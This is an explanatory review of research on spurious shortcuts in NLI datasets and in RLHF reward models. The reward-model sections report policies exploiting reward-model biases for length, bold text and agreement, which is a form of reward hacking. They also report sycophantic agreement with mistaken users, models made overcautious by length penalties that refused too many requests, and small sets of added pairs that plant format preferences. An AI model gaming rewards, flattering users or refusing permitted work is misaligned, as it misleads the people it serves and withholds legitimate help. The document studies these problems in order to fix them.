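A high hypothesis-only score means that a shortcut is available, but a model that sees both sentences may not use it. The SNLI-hard test set contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so all of them are conflict cases for that classifier. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary SNLI and 80.3% on SNLI-hard. A model that relied entirely on the same clues would have scored close to zero on SNLI-hard, so BERT clearly uses the premise as well. The ten-point drop suggests that the clues still influence BERT's predictions, although these pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

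### Language models as writers

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the instructions written for SNLI's crowd workers to GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote three hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each model and from the crowd workers by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of the crowd workers', 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

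BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% on Mistral's pairs, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI. Conflict cases, where this shortcut gives the wrong label, therefore make up 28% of SNLI but only 4% of GPT-4's data. GPT-4's pairs had the most accurate labels, but those labels were also the easiest to predict from the hypothesis alone, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

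The clues in GPT-4's sentence pairs are easy to spot. Given the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", it wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool". The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" similarly often. Some clues came from the prompt, whose example of a neutral hypothesis contained the word "Someone". That word then appeared 4,092 times in Llama's hypotheses, almost always in neutral ones. A simple word-counting classifier using only ten words scored over 60% on each model's data but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

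*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tabulates each BERT classifier's percentage scores on the other writers' hypotheses.

| Trained on | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
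| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new ones from SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently reveal their labels in much the same ways as human-written ones do, but more consistently. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same caption and label, and the researchers read thousands of them and did not find that they merely paraphrased SNLI.

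Having only one writer may be part of the problem. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that adding annotators makes their individual habits cancel out, but habits they share, for example from reading the same instructions, remain. By that reasoning, a dataset written by a single language model is like one written entirely by a single annotator.

Proebsting and Poliak used models from 2023 and deliberately left their output unfiltered. They also didn't train ordinary NLI models on the new pairs, so it's unclear how much a model that sees both sentences would rely on these clues. With conflict cases at 4%, training would do little to discourage that reliance.

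### Should a single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues propose a strict standard for language data, under which no single word should predict the label. They call tasks that meet it competency problems. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic review, so a competent reader doesn't rely on that word alone.

Writers' habits make the standard hard to meet. Suppose a writer thinks of examples that meet it, with two equally common labels. Whenever "amazing" comes up in a negative example, the writer discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. Among the finished examples that contain the word, the share of positive ones is

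1 / (2 − r)

This is 50% if r is 0, two thirds if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 1. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more from the same writer doesn't reduce the bias. It only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues test for it with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If 52% of the examples with a word are positive instead of 50%, z is 0.4 for 100 examples and 4 for 10,000.

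In SNLI, this test picks out many ordinary words, including "for" and "to" with the neutral label and "there" and "near" with entailment. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI. Words with the highest z for a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with the lowest z did. The model might treat the same words differently in full sentences.

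Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, the training set has two positive reviews, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the data is balanced. But a model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

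Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but here the pair alone determines the label, so there would be nothing left to learn. As with the logic problems, if every combination of features in longer texts were balanced, nothing would predict the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balancing is desirable. When a text leaves something out, readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people like gifts or that elephants are taller than zebras. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data without them would have none to use when a text is incomplete.

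The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify reviews should use the word "amazing", and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument rules out balancing everything, but it's a weak reason to keep clues such as "swimming in a pool", which carry no knowledge about the world. It is harder to decide whether to balance words like "not", which do make contradiction more likely.

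### Filtering and rewriting

Wu and colleagues used the z test to filter pairs written by GPT-2, which they had first trained on SNLI or MNLI. They listed features that should not predict the label, including single words, pairs of words, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise and the prediction of a hypothesis-only classifier. Before each batch of new pairs, their program finds the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new pair that would strengthen those links.

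The filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from the GPT-2 model trained on SNLI. The model had evidently learned the crowd workers' habits along with the task, so Wu and colleagues trained it further to avoid the words that revealed the labels.

After training on filtered versions of both SNLI and the new pairs, BERT's accuracy on SNLI-hard rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. The same procedure with MNLI raised its accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, from 54.4% to 67.7%. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so answering "not entailed" more often regardless of the pair would not have produced this gain. Larger models gained less, and some of the improvement may come from the extra data, since the new training sets were 69% and 94% larger than the originals.

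Román Jaimes rewrote premises instead of discarding sentence pairs. The method first finds the pairs of words in SNLI hypotheses that best predict each label. For each example it selects, GPT-5 mini edits the premise as little as possible to change the label, leaving the hypothesis the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", adding "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline turns an entailment into a contradiction. The method keeps only the edits that two language models both approve.

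The original pair and its edited version both go into the training data, so a phrase like "nobody is" occurs equally often with contradiction and entailment. This is feature balancing between only two of the three labels, because the method never creates neutral pairs.

Training only on these twins made the model worse on ordinary SNLI. The final version, called dynamic balanced sampling, therefore mixes them with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs and draws new ones for each pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column counts a pair of twins as correct only if the model gets both right.

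| Training | Ordinary SNLI | Twins, counted separately | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| SNLI, then twins only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| SNLI, then twins mixed with SNLI | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The last two columns show that before the extra training, the model got exactly one twin right in about 36% of cases and both wrong in less than 1%. This pattern is expected if the model often ignores the change in the premise and so gives both twins the same answer. With the mixed training, the share with exactly one right fell to about 19%.

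The test twins came from the same rewriting procedure and focused on many of the same phrases, so this is close to in-distribution accuracy. The gain on new kinds of sentences could be much smaller, as it was with the HANS templates. Román Jaimes did not test the model on SNLI-hard, HANS or any other independent set.

### Writing to fool a model

These methods remove only the clues that someone has listed or a program has counted. An adversarial writer can find others by trial and error. The writer sees a premise, writes a hypothesis and immediately sees how a model classifies it. If the model is wrong and other people agree with the writer's label, the writer usually earns a bonus. The organisers can then train the model on the new examples and start another round against it.

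*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019) did this for three rounds. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reported that training on more rounds improved models on adversarial examples. Mixing these examples with the original training data also improved accuracy on the original tests.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) extended the process to 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To keep this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs as premises and two labels, entailed and not entailed. One group of workers wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed the label checks.

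The main test was a set of about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers had written for the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary data gave the best results in the first four rounds. By round 20, training on data written against the changing model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

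Workers facing the changing model wrote longer sentences and used about 10% more distinct word pairs. Their hypotheses contained only slightly weaker clues to the label than the ordinary ones did. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis beat always choosing the more common label by about 15 percentage points on the adversarial data and 17 on the ordinary data. Its raw accuracies, 69.7% and 75.4%, were further apart because the ordinary data was less evenly split between the labels.

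The link between word overlap and entailment weakened much more. In the ordinary data, 54.2% of the pairs with over 90% overlap were entailments, compared with 41.5% of all pairs. In the data written against the changing model, the shares were almost the same, at 47.3% and 45.4%.

Kaushik and colleagues got less encouraging results on question answering. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either normally or with a bonus for fooling a model. They trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, did 6 to 9 percentage points better on three existing adversarial test sets when trained on questions that fooled BERT. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

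Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT seems to have made the training data too narrow. On questions from the dataset that supplied the passages, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 51.0% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 41.4% after training on those that had fooled BERT. It scored 50.6% after training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT.

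The two studies disagree partly because they ran different numbers of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues ran one, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data did better after one round. The variety of the examples probably matters too. Wallace and colleagues kept correctly labelled hypotheses even if they had not fooled the model. They also changed the model repeatedly, so a trick that worked in one round could fail in the next.

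The studies also used different tests. Wallace and colleagues saw the improvement on new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs used in training. On HANS and on MNLI pairs from unfamiliar kinds of text, the model was about as accurate after training on any of the three groups' data as it was before the experiment. This agrees with the finding that adversarial questions rarely helped on other datasets. The model had already trained on SNLI, MNLI and a third large dataset, so ten paragraphs may be too few to change how it handles other text. Neither study tried many rounds with many premises.

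### Finding shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, describes a method that looks for shortcuts without a human-written list. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. It proposed 625 patterns on MNLI. The method then removes duplicates and faulty code, checks which patterns predict a label in one part of the data and again in another, and keeps the ten strongest.

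The method next tests whether a trained model uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The method then runs the pattern's code to confirm that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. If the edits reliably lower the trained model's probability for the label associated with the pattern, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut the model uses. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label.

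BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern with the strongest effect was an overlap of more than two words between the premise and hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on average. The method also found the familiar link between negation and contradiction, and one between unusually long hypotheses and "neutral". A correlation in the data doesn't by itself show that a model depends on it. Neither model relied on the pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data, which was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis.

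On film reviews, the method found strong patterns such as "excellent" in positive reviews, but BERT appeared to use none of the patterns the method could test. This result is harder to interpret because an edit that keeps a review positive may replace one word of praise with another. The edits test only the model's answers, not the computation behind them. They can also change more than the intended pattern and often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. The method also misses shortcuts that a short program can't express, such as those based on topic or style.

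A developer can use the patterns the method finds to correct the training. The best correction trains a second model on the patterns alone and makes the main model learn more from the examples that the patterns don't explain. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0%, and lowered its MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Developers can also weaken a shortcut without changing the examples, using a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a prompt that tells the model to use the shortcut, so the model may learn to use it mainly when told to. They leave the prompt out after training.

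## Reward models that score length, format and agreement

Most readers can agree on the label of an NLI pair, but a request to a chatbot for advice or an explanation often has no single right answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. They sample two or more answers to the same prompt from language models, and a judge (a paid worker, a user or another language model) picks the best one. Some datasets need no judge. One built from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, counts the answer with more upvotes as better. In another, RLCD, a language model writes the worse answer after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

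Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train another language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data generator here includes both the models that wrote the answers and the judge, and a reward model can learn the tendencies of either.

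### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the standard training objective. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that the judge prefers one response over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the judge's choice as the correct label.

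Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the pairs. A model that uses only length and always scores the longer answer higher is right on 65% of the pairs. Its loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The conflict cases are the pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

If the judge is always right, conflict cases make up 35% of this data, far more than in the bracket strings or MNLI. That should discourage the shortcut, but judges often disagree about which answer is better, so nobody knows how many of those pairs any rule could get right. A developer who sees an accuracy of 65% can't tell whether the other 35% comes from noise in the judgments or from a shortcut. In real data, the shortcut often matches fewer of the judges' choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that preferring the longer answer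 matches 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

### Why optimisation makes the shortcut worse

A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails as often as its inputs include conflict cases, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A reward model's inputs come from the policy, which is trained to produce whatever scores highly. If padding raises the score, the policy will produce padded answers, which are conflict cases because they are longer without being better.

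Developers limit this by penalising the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β)

In the example, the longer answer scores 0.62 more than the shorter one. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which matches the judges' preference. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.86¹⁰, or about 490. A model that started out writing long and short answers equally often would then write the long one 99.8% of the time, even though the judges preferred it only 65% of the time.

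### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent progress in early open RLHF came from length. They trained reward models on three sets of pairs and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of questions with human judgments, from 203 to 257 on the Stack Exchange data, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

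They then sorted the answers into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. Better content should raise scores even among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in score remained within the bands, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. In a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figure was 15%.

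Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. The policies trained with real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of their comparisons.

The judges may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the only explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length formula did (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length, which made its answers better as well as longer.

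### Format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested for bias toward other surface features in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a feature such as bold text and made copies without it. An unbiased scorer should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with links in 87.25% and the one with emojis in 86.75%. A reward model called FsfairX chose the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs but the one with emojis in only 15%.

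People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the winning answers tended to be longer and have more bold text and lists. In another dataset, GPT-4 generally picked answers with these features more often than people did, and it also tended to pick answers with emojis and links, for which people showed no such preference. A developer who replaces human judges with GPT-4 to save money may therefore add new shortcuts. The comparison is rough, though, because the two datasets contain different answers, and well-formatted answers may also have better content.

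A very small number of answer pairs can make a reward model prefer a format. Zhang and colleagues started with up to 71,600 pairs, removed all those containing the format they wanted to study, and added pairs that differed only in that the winning answer had the format. They trained a reward model on each mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
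| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition is at most about 100 pairs. So few were enough partly because the two answers in each added pair differ only in format, so the model can lower its loss on that pair only by scoring the format. Also, no other training pair contains the format, so nothing contradicts the preference. In ordinary data, where badly formatted answers sometimes win, the same number of pairs would probably have less effect.

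Zhang and colleagues used four of their reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained a Llama 3 model to favour the best ones. Its answers contained more bold text and lists after training with any of the four. This happened even with the reward model whose training data had every pair with such formatting removed and none added.

Features such as vagueness are harder to isolate because a vague answer may also be shorter or longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore has a language model rewrite an answer twice, first to make it broad and general, then to make it concrete again at roughly the same length. A preference between the two rewrites can't come from a large difference in length.

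### Agreement

Reward models can also learn to favour answers that agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct, and the conflict cases are prompts in which the user is mistaken. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of human comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also cite evidence that models give fewer correct answers when the user suggests a wrong one.

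Agreement may be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, perhaps because disagreeing takes more explanation. A reward for brevity could therefore encourage agreement. However, the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured agreement using yes-or-no verdicts that the models had given separately.

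### Balancing length

The obvious remedy is feature balancing, as with word overlap and negation in NLI. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs so that the longer answer won as often as it lost at every length difference. A model that uses only length is then right 50% of the time on the training data.

On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. Scores there still rose with length even though length no longer predicted the winner, possibly because the model was scoring other features that longer answers tend to have.

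Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the experiment on WebGPT with a different model and found a smaller loss of accuracy. They also divided the test pairs by whether the judge had preferred the longer answer. The last column of the table shows their method, ALBM, which scores length and quality separately and weights length according to the prompt.

| | Original data | Length-balanced data | ALBM |
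|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 63.2% |
| Errors where the longer answer won | 19.5% | 44.3% | 30.5% |
| Errors where the shorter answer won | 64.2% | 37.2% | 46.6% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

Balancing more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer answer was preferred. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as evidence that balancing removes useful information. Bu and colleagues argue that some questions, such as requests to explain something to a five-year-old, call for longer answers, and that balancing wrongly treats length as irrelevant for every question.

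The argument is reasonable, but these error rates are weak evidence for it. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the judge's choice alone, so the first group includes every pair in which the longer answer won, whether it was better or the judge just favoured its length. Any model that stops favouring long answers will tend to do worse on that group and better on the other. If the two groups were equally common, the original model would score 58.2% and the balanced one 59.2%. By that measure, balancing removed a bias that was useful on test data with the same bias, without making the model worse at judging answers. ALBM would score 61.5%, which suggests that letting the prompt determine the role of length helps.

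The policies give better evidence of harm from balancing. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 125 after training with the balanced reward model, and 261 after training with the original one. When GPT-4o compared answers from the two trained policies, it preferred the balanced reward model's policy in 25% of comparisons and the original reward model's in 45%. Even on prompts where people had preferred the shorter answer, the balanced policy lost slightly more often than it won (34% to 30%). Balancing had apparently replaced a preference for long answers with one for answers that were too short, although GPT-4o may itself favour length.

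Balancing had better results elsewhere. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of Singhal's experiments, judges preferred the balanced policy to the standard one 57% of the time on Stack Exchange, but only 44% of the time on RLCD. The balanced policy did better on Stack Exchange even though its reward model was less accurate. A less accurate reward model can therefore produce a better policy if the lost accuracy came from a shortcut the policy would have exploited.

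### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a single feature also risks pushing the policy toward other shortcuts, which they call reward bias substitution. Once length no longer raises the score, training still pushes the policy to raise it, and other shortcuts may be the easiest way.

The main example is confidence. A model that is unsure of an answer may add qualifications, which make the answer longer. A bias towards length rewards these qualifications, but reward models also tend to score confident answers higher than otherwise identical ones. The two biases partly cancel out, so removing only the bias towards length leaves nothing to offset the bias towards confidence.

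A simplified version of their mathematical model makes this exact. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features that are normally distributed in the starting model's answers. Optimising the policy then changes the average of feature j by

(1/β) × sum over all features k of (weight of k × covariance of j and k)

The covariance measures how far two features rise and fall together. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model puts a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence. Suppose also that each feature has a variance of 1 and that their covariance is −0.5, because longer answers sound less sure. The weight on confidence then raises the policy's confidence by 0.5 and the weight on length lowers it by 0.5, so it doesn't change. If a developer sets the weight on length to zero, the policy's confidence rises by 0.5, even though the reward model scores confidence exactly as it did before.

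If the covariance were +0.5, confidence would rise by 1 without the correction and by only 0.5 with it, so removing one bias would also weaken the other. Whether substitution happens therefore depends on how the features correlate in the starting model's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues think the usual tests can't detect whether correcting a reward model will work. Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The researchers proved that the same reward model, with the same correction and the same results on that set, can lead to success, substitution (a shift to another shortcut) or overcorrection (worse answers without such a shift), depending only on the starting model. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the set would not help developers predict which will happen.

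The proof shows that such tests can't guarantee success, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark correlated with a policy's performance, at 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several answers and at 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each version with four random seeds. They then asked the trained models trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had them state how confident they were.

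| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Their confidence also predicted less reliably whether they were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them. The multiple-choice score stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that score and the answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

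The results fit substitution but don't establish it. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the harm could have come from the pressure to be brief. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the rise, as they acknowledge. The 41% accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Agreement did not change significantly. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. It changed the score directly, whereas balancing the training pairs would change what the reward model learns and could have different effects.

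Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, three other models trained with a similar length penalty became overcautious and refused too many requests, but nobody compared their refusals with those of an unpenalised model. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases preferred bold text less strongly than the original did (77.5%, down from 95.5%) but preferred lists more strongly (84%, up from 68.5%).

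### The case for correcting one feature

Correcting for length alone has often worked. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates how scores usually vary with length and subtracts that trend, without retraining the reward model. This raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.11 points. It also improved policies, as measured by judges that adjusted for length.

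Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When judges adjusted for length, the answers picked after correction did better for two reward models, worse for two and about the same for one, with all differences under two percentage points. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

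A second method, developed earlier by some of the same researchers, removes the direction in the reward model's activations that best separates long answers from short ones. It improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, and made them worse for the fifth (46.2%). Changing the activations directly alters part of the model's mechanism but doesn't show which features the model uses instead.

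Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward biases. They found that none had measured enough to rule out substitution and that five had made answers worse in at least one setting. The lack of measurement isn't evidence that substitution happened in the others, and a correction that leaves some substitution can still be worthwhile if answers improve overall.

### What would show substitution

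To find out, a developer has to examine the answers that policies write after training. The simplest design trains two copies of the same model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one. The developer then compares their answers for length, formatting, stated confidence, refusals and agreement with mistaken users, and measures accuracy with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's preferences. Substitution would shift the answers towards another shortcut without making them more accurate. If accuracy fell and none of the other features changed, overcorrection would be more likely, and a weaker correction might work better.

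Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two different starting models, because the link between features can differ between them. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings or the reward model's accuracy, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A correction that widens the spread could therefore make the policy exploit every remaining shortcut more strongly.

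These comparisons can detect a shift but not its cause. To test whether confidence is responsible, a developer could check whether the reward model prefers the more confident of two equally long answers to the same prompt, then repeat the length-penalty experiment with that preference removed as well. If TriviaQA accuracy recovered, confidence probably caused the loss. If it stayed low, the cause would be either the pressure to be brief or an unmeasured shortcut.

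## Rewriting the answer pairs that train reward models

Length balancing and length penalties correct for a single feature that the developer has already identified, and they can push the policy towards another shortcut. Several research groups have instead changed the answer pairs that reward models learn from, hoping to weaken many shortcuts at once, including ones nobody has identified.

### Answers to other prompts

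Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the judge prefers a long answer with bullet points to a short one. A reward model could learn from this pair to prefer more useful answers, or just bullet points. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) would add a pair in which the short egg answer beats a long, bulleted answer about mortgages.

They assume that a preference can have two causes: how well an answer meets the prompt, and what they call an artifact, a feature such as length or a stock phrase that anyone could spot without seeing the prompt. In ordinary data both answers address the prompt, so the two causes can vary together, and if they always do, no amount of data will separate their effects. Pairing an answer with a different prompt separates them, because it changes how well the answer fits but not its length or format.

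For each prompt, Liu and colleagues take its two answers and the four answers to two other random prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Eight pairs combine an answer to the prompt with an off-topic one, and the on-topic answer always wins. The other six contain two off-topic answers and count as ties. On-topic and off-topic answers come from the same collection, so length can't predict the winner in the eight mixed pairs. If the longer answer won 60% of the original pairs, it would win only about 51% of all the pairs that have a winner.

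Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach a model much, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This filtering is a form of adversarial mixing. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Training therefore takes more compute, but nobody has to write or judge any new answers.

Training on these pairs doesn't necessarily remove the artifact's influence, although Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it does. A model can fit all the new pairs and still use length if it prefers on-topic answers to off-topic ones, scores all off-topic answers equally, and chooses the longer of two on-topic answers. Like the patched leap-year rule, this rule gets the added examples right but isn't the intended one.

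The experiments suggest that the new reward model relied less on length. Liu and colleagues used it to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. Each pair consisted of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five for a prompt. With the new reward model, the policy's answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The win rate was still 51.7% without the tied pairs, so nearly all of the gain in win rate came from the other additions.

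Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning problems fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning answers in the training data. The new reward model was less likely than an ordinary one to pick answers that began with this phrase.

This evidence covers scores and policy behaviour, but not the reward model's mechanism. The method doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but it assumes they are visible in the answer without the prompt. Agreement with a mistaken user doesn't meet this assumption, because it depends on what the user said.

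### Answers that differ in one real quality

A reward model learns little about spotting subtle errors from a pair in which one answer is plainly off topic, such as an answer about mortgages to a question about eggs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that creates closer comparisons. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in just one. For example, it might change the boiling time for a hard-boiled egg from ten minutes to two and leave everything else alone. The original is labeled the better answer, and a preference for length or bullet points doesn't help the reward model predict that label.

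Some edits inevitably change the style too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the pair could still teach the model to prefer length. Crome therefore reuses the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the two egg answers appear under a question about mortgages, neither is useful, and the model should score them equally. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

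½ log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + ½ log(1 + e^(Δ))

which is lowest when Δ is zero.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and a paraphrase of it. These worked less well on RewardBench. They attribute this partly to paraphrases that accidentally changed the content. A third kind of tie, in which the language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content, gave the best results on reWordBench. That benchmark changes the wording or layout of test pairs without changing which answer is better.

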